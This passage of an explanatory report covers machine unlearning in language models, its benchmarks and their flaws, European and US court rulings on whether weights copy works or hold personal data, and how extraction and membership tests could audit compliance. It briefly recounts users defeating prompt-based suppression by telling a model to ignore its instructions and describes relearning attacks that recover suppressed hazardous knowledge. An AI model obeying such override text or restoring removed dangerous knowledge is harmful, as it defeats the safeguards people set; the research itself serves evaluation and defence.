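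Deletion also affects only the copy the operator controls. Zhao and colleagues released their database publicly, so an entry removed from the original would remain in every copy already downloaded, and anyone who reconnected an old copy would get the fact back without retraining. Detached weights carry a similar risk. A developer might keep a model's biology neurons in a separate file for approved researchers, but if that file leaked, anyone with the rest of the model could restore the knowledge immediately. Someone with a model trained on filtered data would have to find suitable text and train the knowledge back in.

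## Removing facts after training

Many removal requests concern a model that people already use. Its developer can retrain it without the disputed material, which is reliable but very expensive. The developer can instead adjust the existing weights, which is cheap, but the effects are hard to determine.

### Why exact removal means retraining

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why a developer can't simply subtract one example's contribution from the final weights. Each training update starts from the weights that all earlier updates produced, so an example from early in training influences every later step. The order of the examples is partly random, and many different sets of weights would fit the data equally well. The researchers knew of no efficient way to measure how a single example affected the final weights.

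Training without a given example could produce many different models, each with some probability. Bourtoule and colleagues call removal of that example exact if it produces the same models with the same probabilities. The most convincing way to achieve this is to retrain from scratch without the example.

They also propose a version that takes less computation, called SISA. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved before the model trained on that example. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 19 points. SISA works poorly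 for repeated facts. If a plumber's phone number is on 300 pages, a random split would almost certainly put at least one of those pages in every shard, so all 20 models would need retraining.

Even perfect retraining removes only the examples listed for removal. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything a model learned about a concept, including from examples that nobody listed. If the plumber lists 10 of his 300 pages, perfect untraining gives him a model still trained on the other 290.

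### Suppressing an answer or removing it

Since retraining a large language model for each request is impractical, most research aims for an approximation. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Suppose a model should lose the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, and the choice is between 1948 and 1949. The information is gone only if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance differences, had the answer been 1949 instead of 1948. In symbols,

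I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I, the mutual information, measures how much one reveals about the other. If the weights still depend on the answer but the model no longer gives it, the method has suppressed the answer without removing the information.

The simplest approach is gradient ascent on the forget set, the same reversed training that DETER uses. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. Because the loss on the forget set can rise without limit, training can keep damaging the model long after the unwanted answer has become improbable.

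*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps only the rejected ones, which here are the answers to forget. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the loss, known as NPO, as

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_θ / p_ref)^β)

The average runs over the forget set. p_θ is the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, and p_ref is the probability that the original model gave it. The two are equal at the start, when NPO pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as the probability falls, at a rate that β controls. With β = 1, once the answer is 100 times less probable than before, the push is only about 2% as strong. The loss can't fall below zero, which makes training less likely to continue until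 the model collapses. But the formula contains only output probabilities, so a model could lower the loss by suppressing the answer while keeping the fact in its weights.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that its activations in certain layers move towards a random direction when it reads text from the forget set. Later layers then receive little useful information. A second term in the loss keeps the activations close to their original values on the retain set.

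### Editing one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model. ROME treats a matrix in one of the middle layers as a memory whose input identifies a subject and whose output carries information about that subject. It calculates an output that would make the model give a different answer, then slightly changes the matrix so that the subject produces that output. A developer could use ROME to make a model give the wrong town as Napoleon's birthplace.

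ROME edits a fact in one direction only. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" gives the example of a model that stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. The paper presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to make large numbers of changes.

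ROME does not reliably delete the original fact either. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) counts a fact as recovered if it appears among an attacker's 20 best guesses. Attackers recovered 38% of the edited facts with access to the weights and 29% without it. A modified method reduced the 38% to 2.4%, but it may not resist attacks that were not tested. The defense tried against attackers without the weights did not work. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's change also has a recognizable mathematical form, which can reveal the edited layer.

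### TOFU, WMDP and their weaknesses

Two benchmarks from early 2024 shaped how researchers measure unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created TOFU, the set of questions about 200 invented authors described earlier. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for dangerous knowledge that models acquire in pretraining, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A method does well if the model's score on these questions falls while its score on MMLU, a general exam, does not.

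Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that 31% of the 72 unlearning papers they surveyed from 2024 used TOFU or WMDP. They also showed that suppressing answers can earn a nearly perfect score on TOFU without changing the model's weights. A program that refuses whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or answer scored at least 99.7% on TOFU's forget sets and 100% on its retain sets.

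Small changes to the questions also exposed damage that the benchmarks had missed. Thaker and colleagues asked about two authors in the same prompt, one the model was meant to forget and one it was meant to retain. With some methods, the model refused both questions or answered both. In another test, they replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The right answer was still available, and the original model generally did slightly better than before the change. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points, to near chance, apparently because RMU had trained it to fail whenever certain words appeared.

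Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how strongly each weight affects the loss on a given kind of text, and how much unlearning changed that pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU's effect was clearly not confined to its target. It changed the pattern by 7.1% for WMDP's dangerous material and by 6.0% for material from the same fields that the model should keep, but by only 0.2% for general text. The model's perplexity on this related material also rose roughly a hundredfold. Three of the 12 methods they tested changed the pattern by less than 1% on every kind of text. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that even a large change would not prove removal.

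Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its method on them but warns that a low WMDP score alone is not enough to show selective forgetting.

### When some removed facts bring back others

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only suppresses them. Retraining a model on the removed facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into a group of 628 and a group of 157. They applied unlearning to both groups, trained the model on only the larger group, and tested it on the smaller one. If the model could again recall facts in the smaller group, the information must still have been in the weights.

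They tested Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The measure was

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after the extra training / original model's accuracy after the same training

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, counting only versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU badly damaged the model, most of its accuracy on the targeted facts came back. These methods had therefore mostly suppressed the facts rather than removed them.

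The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing among four choices would give at least 25%, so those two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. This is a serious problem for TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, because a method that works there may fail on facts from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise finds that models that handle both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

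Deeb and Roger checked whether the test misses facts that are hidden one by one. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then changed only the second half to suppress some people's birthdays and keep others, so the information had to remain. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, then rose to 83% after training on some of them. The test can still miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. It is also unsuitable for skills such as coding, which don't divide into unrelated facts.

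### Other wordings, inferences and later training

Unlearning may suppress a fact only for particular wordings of a question, leaving it available to someone who asks differently. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from scientific papers and used one set for unlearning. When they applied gradient ascent plus a retain set to the open model OLMo 3 7B, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the others.

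In some of their other experiments, the effect did carry over. When they used NPO to remove medical claims from Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on the first set and from 56% to 15% on the second. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65 to 47, so general damage may explain much of the forgetting.

As with filtering, the facts that remain may imply a deleted one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with invented family relationships. None of the methods tested could remove even one fact, together with the means of deducing it, without harming the model's other knowledge.

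Forgotten content can even return by accident. Suppressed biology knowledge came back when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. In such cases the content was only suppressed, so a developer could restore it unintentionally with a routine update.

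### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers the best response to these failures. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. If unlearning leaves the information in the first model's weights but keeps it out of the outputs, a student that starts from random weights should learn only what is in the outputs.

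They first showed why the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers later trained both students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can thus give practically the same answers while only one still holds the unwanted knowledge.

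Developers don't usually have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new student model. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The approach also worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, though less well when the unlearning step had been poor.

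Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α made relearning slower but required more computation. At its strongest setting, this method, UNDO, produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

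These small-model results are good evidence of removal, but the evidence from a more realistic test is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B for the biology and computer security parts of WMDP. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suggest that they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

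Distilling a model just to delete one phone number would make no sense, because it costs more than half as much as retraining. But many developers already distill large models into cheaper ones, and they could apply unlearning first at little extra cost. The original large model would still hold the information, so they would have to stop using it or keep it private. Lee and colleagues removed whole subjects, not single facts. A student model copies probabilities as well as final answers, so if the unlearned model still gives a real address a slightly higher probability than false ones, the student might learn to do the same.

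Distillation can also start from already trained weights instead of fresh ones, but this gives weaker evidence that the information is gone. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as if it always had a prompt telling it not to discuss Harry Potter. With the prompt alone, before distillation, the model's score on questions about the books fell from 40.0 to 4.5, but returned to 37.6 when users told it to ignore its instructions. After distillation, the score under the same attack was only 7.3. This shows that distillation made the suppression harder to override, but doesn't show that it removed the information.

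### Hundreds of requests in sequence

A company that runs a popular model would receive removal requests continually, and the damage from each removal could add up. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 requests in a row. Their method, FIT, skips text that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler unlearning where the model's loss is more sensitive to the text, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers each time.

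The researchers fine-tuned models on invented personal details, copyrighted-style text and harmful claims, then removed part of this material. The forget and retain scores below measure how closely the model matches one that never trained on the removed items, with 1 as a perfect match. The results are for Llama 3 8B after 300 removal requests.

| Method | Forget score | Retain score | MMLU | GSM8K |
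|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never trained on the removed items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a term that protects the retain set | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, while FIT preserved almost all of its general ability. But FIT's retain score of 0.71 means that it noticeably changed the model's performance on the invented items it was supposed to keep. FIT also resisted recovery fairly well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other material or compressed its weights. However, the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and the recovery tests did not use any of the removed items, so the study is stronger evidence of durable suppression than of removal.

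Two other papers report progress with repeated deletion requests. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts each update to interfere less with earlier deletions, and preserves more general performance without weakening the forgetting. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) removes four real subjects, including the Challenger disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship, one after another from Llama 3.2 3B. These subjects are closer to real requests than invented facts are, but the paper checks how improbable the answers have become, which measures suppression rather than removal.

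*ICCU* (2026) instead collects removal requests into batches and adds rules to the model's prompt telling it to refuse questions about those facts. This deliberately suppresses the facts without changing the weights, so it avoids the damage that builds up over repeated changes. A company could use such rules to immediately stop its chatbot from giving out the plumber's number, then leave his pages out of its next pretraining run. That wouldn't help with a model whose weights are already public, since anyone running their own copy can leave out the rules.

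## What the law says a model may contain

The law partly determines whether a developer must remove a fact from the weights or can just suppress it. Copyright covers an author's expression, such as the wording of a novel, but not facts. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, however it is worded. A model that can recount every event in a biography without reciting its text could therefore comply with copyright law and still break data protection law.

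Both raise the question of whether the weights contain the protected material or merely allow the model to produce it. If the weights contain it, storing or distributing the model could be unlawful even when a filter blocks every output that would reproduce it.

### Nine songs in Munich and a photo library in London

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich I Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the court held that a language model can memorize protected texts and that fixing them in the model already counts as reproduction under copyright law. Showing the lyrics to a user was a further infringement. An output filter would prevent that further infringement but leave the lyrics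 in the model.

The court also rejected OpenAI's defense based on the text and data mining exception. The exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them automatically, for example to find patterns and trends, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that it did not cover lyrics memorized in the weights. The decision is under appeal, according to *GEMA v Suno*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows on the court's next AI ruling.

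A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court of England and Wales reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the judge found that no version's weights had ever contained or stored an infringing copy.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty had dropped its claim about training, which took place outside the UK, and argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because making it involved copying, even if it kept none of the photographs. The judge therefore didn't have to decide what would follow if a claimant showed that particular works were in the weights, as GEMA did in Munich. The judge later gave Getty permission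 to appeal.

### Six melodies from Suno

The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company that generates songs from short text prompts. According to Conventus Law's summary of the full judgment, Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including six compositions from GEMA's repertoire, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

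GEMA's prompts contained a song's lyrics, its title and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Some of the outputs still had the original tune. The court reasoned that lyrics restrict which syllables fall on stressed beats but leave the shape of the melody open, since a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. It concluded that the original melody must have come from the model. GEMA had entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, but the court said that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same each time.

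This resembles the comparison with unseen text that Cooper and colleagues recommend, but the court relied on argument instead of measurement. It refused to appoint an expert and accepted one matching output per song. A stronger test would have used lyrics from songs released after the training data ended and counted how often Suno produced their real melodies by chance. That rate seems very unlikely to be anywhere near one in 176, so the court was probably right about these six songs.

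Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had never claimed the weights held all of it, and that models tend to retain works that appear often. The capacity estimates support the court, because a model with room for only a tiny share of its training text can still hold many complete works.

In the Suno judgment, the court also relaxed its standard for memorization. In the OpenAI case, it had said that the model took over the lyrics completely. For Suno, it was enough that the weights had absorbed at least part of a work's content, beyond the patterns and correlations a model normally extracts. Audio models discard fine detail by design, and the court compared this to an MP3 file, which keeps only what people can hear. It compared the way a song is spread across the weights to a kind of JPEG file whose information is also scattered.

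Suno argued that a copy must have a stable location from which someone can retrieve it repeatedly. The court thought that full access to the weights met this condition and that the law didn't require repeatable retrieval anyway. Suno therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that training never stores a song in one particular place.

PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the order requires Suno to stop storing the six works as parameters or other data structures in the model. Suppressing the songs in the output would not satisfy that wording. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says the ruling confirms that AI companies need a license and must pay the creators. Suno can appeal.

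The court also applied American copyright law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's defense of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. It did not decide whether the weights are a reproduction under American law.

### How much the mining exception permits

In the Suno case, the court accepted that the text and data mining exception can apply to AI training and that it permits the copies an analysis needs, such as backups and files converted to another format. The court considered memorization different because the model then contains the work itself and not just information about it. The exception gives authors no payment, so extending it to memorized works would leave those authors unprotected.

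The court then stated, much more broadly, that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not permit training on protected works at all. Taken literally, this would rule out most large models in Germany unless their developers bought licenses. Deduplication and goldfish loss reduce memorization but do not fully prevent it, and the differential privacy guarantee weakens when a work appears many times in the training data.

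An opinion delivered at the EU's highest court takes a different view. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and in the chatbot's answers. Maciej Szpunar is the advocate general, who proposes a solution before the judges decide the case. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because the publisher's right covers only online uses, which don't include training. He nevertheless advises that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

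KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes two limits he places on this permission. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protections. They must also respect an owner's machine-readable objection, for example in the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Suno would breach the first limit because it defeated a YouTube mechanism that prevents downloading, and the Munich court held for the same reason that the company had no lawful access.

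*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) separates the copying done up to the end of training from the question of whether "the trained model in itself" is a copy. Szpunar discusses both in the part of the opinion on hypothetical questions, where he warns that some of his views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who began their deliberations in November 2026 with no date set for a judgment.

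If the judges adopt Szpunar's general rule, German courts could hardly hold that unavoidable memorization puts all training outside the exception. The narrower Munich finding might still stand, since permission to copy a song for analysis doesn't obviously extend to keeping the song in the product.

The opinion also covers designs that look facts up while answering. Szpunar considers a chatbot that retrieves a news article and answers from it. He says the publisher's right protects the article's expression, not the news it reports, so the chatbot may repeat the facts. It can infringe if it accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer recognizably reuses the article's expression to the point that nobody needs to read the original.

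The publisher's only example probably fails that test. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that someone asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a 25-meter-long pool that the article never mentioned.

### Whether the model is a copy

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. A disk that stores a model's weights is a material object. If the model has memorized an article, someone can reproduce the article by running the model, so by their reasoning the disk is a copy of the article. Nobody can read the article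 by looking at the weights, but the definition also covers objects that need a machine to play them, such as DVDs.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject the argument that the person who writes the prompt does the copying. The economist Tyler Cowen made that argument in a joke, saying that anyone could find a New York Times article on a toothpick by measuring it precisely enough and translating the measurements into words. The instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the article, whereas a prompt can be far shorter than the text it produces. Training also makes a model much more likely to produce some texts than others. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether copies in a model infringe copyright, since a court might still find fair use.

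Critics of this view think it stretches the idea of a copy too far. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes recognizing a copy only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critic of the first Munich ruling distinguishes the training files, which are clearly copies, from the finished model, which is a huge table of weights. Larroyed (2025), as described in MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, goes further and challenges any use of memorization as a legal concept.

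Weights differ from files, but that doesn't show that they hold no copy, since a compressed file also looks nothing like the text it stores. The "normal use" test is more plausible because it doesn't count a model as a copy of something that only a laboratory could recover. But normal use depends on the software around the model, so the same weights could stop being a copy when a company adds a filter and become one again when somebody removes it.

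In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) try to predict what American courts will do. They find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, and expect courts to take a functional approach in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They call this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, but says he had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper also co-wrote the earlier paper, and the two are compatible because the earlier one explains what a model contains, while this one predicts what courts will treat as a copy.

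### A song that appears once in a million attempts

The two approaches give different answers for a work that a model can produce but almost never does. Suppose a model given a song's title writes all the lyrics correctly once in a million attempts. Someone would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the complete lyrics once.

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the model has memorized the lyrics and is a copy of them, because the definition allows reconstruction by any means and one success in a million attempts is far too frequent to be luck. The model would not contain a copy under the standard of the courts that Lemley and Cooper discuss, because extraction that takes three million attempts is presumably not straightforward.

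However, the answer under their test depends on how much text a court considers. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of reproducing 300 tokens has an average probability of 95.5% of getting each token right. If the difficulty is spread evenly, it has about a 10% chance of writing any 50-token stretch correctly, given the preceding lines. A user who typed in the first verse could get the next few lines in about ten attempts. Parts of the song would be quite easy to extract even though the full song would be nearly impossible, and copyright can protect a substantial part of a work as well as the whole. Courts that adopt an ease-of-extraction test will therefore have to choose a length and decide how much of the text the user may supply.

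The Munich court's reasoning would favor the songwriter on whether the weights contain a reproduction, because the court didn't require repeatable retrieval. Even a rare song could count if GEMA could prove that the weights held it. Proving that by prompting would be hard, because 176 prompts would almost certainly not produce the song. A tester with access to the weights could instead calculate the probability that the model would produce it, as in the book tests.

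The court's finding that Suno communicated the songs to the public would be harder to repeat if a model reproduced them far less often. The court thought that Suno reached a public even if only one in 176 attempts produced a recognizable song, and noted that the service had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. If the rate were one in a million and each of those visitors entered the right prompt once, about two of them would get the song.

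### When a model counts as anonymous

Unlike copyright law, data protection law has no general exclusion for facts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR applies to storing and sharing a model if its weights contain such information, but not if the model is anonymous. Where it applies, people may be able to demand erasure.

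The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone could extract, directly from the model, personal data about the people whose data went into its training, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

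Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. So the result can differ between a model whose weights anyone can download and one that stays on a company's servers. The board wants regulators to judge each model individually and look at the developer's evidence, such as how it chose its data and how well the model resisted attacks.

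The test allows some risk, but the board gives no number for "insignificant". The risk must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average isn't enough. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the models almost never completed a contact detail when the prompt gave few hints, which might satisfy the second condition for most people. But one plumber whose phone number appears on 300 pages could still prevent the whole model from being anonymous.

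A one-in-a-million chance that a model will output a memorized item means something different for a phone number than for a song. If an attacker knows all but seven digits, a random guess is right once in ten million attempts. A model that produces the right number once in a million attempts does only ten times better, and the attacker cannot recognize the right number when it appears. Identifying it as the most frequent answer would take many millions of attempts. This risk is arguably insignificant. However, the same model might still rank the right number first on a short list of candidates, which a regulator who counted only unprompted answers would miss.

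Hamburg's data protection authority took a contrary view in a July 2024 discussion paper, five months before the board's opinion. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, storing a model is not a use of personal data, and people can request access, correction or erasure only for the inputs and outputs of the system around it. The authority accepted that the law still applies to training and to outputs.

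Hamburg's argument from tokens is weak. Books are also made of tokens, yet researchers have extracted nearly all of one book from a model's weights, and the translation tests suggest that models store some phone numbers too. Hamburg's other argument, that recovering personal data from a model can take disproportionate effort, is much better supported for people whose details appear only once or twice. But whether it holds depends on the model and the person, and the board's test covers both.

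### What a right to erasure reaches

If a model isn't anonymous, a person can in principle ask its developer to erase their data from the weights. In its guidance, France's regulator, the CNIL, expects developers to test whether people can extract personal data from a model before treating it as anonymous. When someone makes a valid request about a model that isn't anonymous, the CNIL considers retraining the fullest response and allows developers to handle several requests in one periodic retraining. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts other measures, such as a reliable output filter, which suppresses the data without removing it from the weights.

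A request to one developer may leave the same detail in many other models. Developers often fine-tune an open model and release the result under a new name, and the new model can retain whatever the original had memorized. The CNIL has released a tool that traces which open models were built from which others. Someone who finds their address in one model can use the tool to identify the models it came from and the models built on it, then contact their developers. The tool shows where a detail might have spread, but it doesn't test whether a particular model still contains it.

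No court has settled whether a model's weights contain personal data. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024 over its handling of personal data in ChatGPT, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. That court did not decide what the weights contain, so its ruling supports neither Hamburg's position nor the board's.

Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This is a functional test like the one Lemley and Cooper predict for copyright, but the statute doesn't specify how often a system must output the information. The law also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. A plumber who put his phone number on a public website might therefore have no right to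 have it deleted, while a patient whose records leaked probably would have that right.

EU law may move closer to accepting suppression. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, which is still pending. One part would require developers to remove especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, if they find it in an AI model despite their efforts to keep it out. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, the developer could instead prevent the model from disclosing the data or using it in outputs.

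The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal for anyone who holds it but has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else does. A company that only runs another developer's model might then argue that the weights are anonymous in its hands. That argument would be weak if the chatbot gives the plumber's number when a user types his name, because the company could type the name too.

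## How compliance could be checked and enforced

One well-controlled extraction can disprove a developer's claim that a model doesn't contain a certain fact. Failed extractions can't prove the claim, however many there are, but an auditor can calculate how strongly they support it.

### What a run of failures is worth

Suppose a tester sends a model the same prompt n times, and the model never gives the plumber's phone number. As with book passages, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single attempt produces the number. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

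(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 failures, p is probably below 3 in 10,000.

Passing a test of 10,000 attempts is weak assurance for a popular service. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of making the model give out a memorized number, the test will miss it 99% of the time. If users then send the prompt a billion times, the model will give out the number about 1,000 times. A tester would need about 3 million attempts that don't produce the number to show that the probability is below one in a million.

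The bound also applies only to the prompt and settings tested. A tester could draw each prompt at random from a record of what users type. Then p is the average rate in ordinary use, and the limit is again 3/n. But an attacker looks for the worst prompt, and the average rate is a poor guide to the rate for that prompt. A tester who has the weights can calculate p directly for a particular wording, as in the book tests, but still has to choose the right prompt.

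### Was the text in the training data?

Some rules concern what a developer trained on, regardless of what the model can now output. Membership inference tries to determine from the model alone whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error on the text and classifies the text as a "member" if the error is below a cutoff.

This works only when a model is large relative to its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship, measuring success with a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 7 training tokens per parameter, the curve predicted a score of 0.55 and the measured score was 0.546. At 100 or more tokens per parameter, the predicted score is 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The prediction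 applies to the average text and does not cover texts repeated many times in the training data.

A stronger test might do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one that trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and computes

Λ = Pr(observed error | trained with the text) / Pr(observed error | trained without it)

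In one study, researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models to test whether particular texts were in a model's training data, an effort no ordinary claimant could afford. For models trained for one pass over a dataset of the recommended size, the chance that the test ranked a random text from the training data above a random text outside it never reached 70%. For the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, it was 55%. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently identified as one model's training data, 287 were not in it.

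The 713 correct answers also didn't show what someone could extract. Someone would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of those texts. A model can therefore show signs of having trained on a text that it will almost never output.

Membership scores also give little help to a tester who has some output and wants to know whether it is real training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model the first halves of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations of each. Picking the continuation with the highest probability under the model gave the right text 50.8% of the time, and the best of ten other scores raised this to 51.0%. Almost half of the top guesses were still wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had chosen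 passages that were fairly easy to extract.

### False positives

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations if few of the tested texts were in the training data. If π is the share that were, then

share of accusations that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of members that the test catches and FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags.

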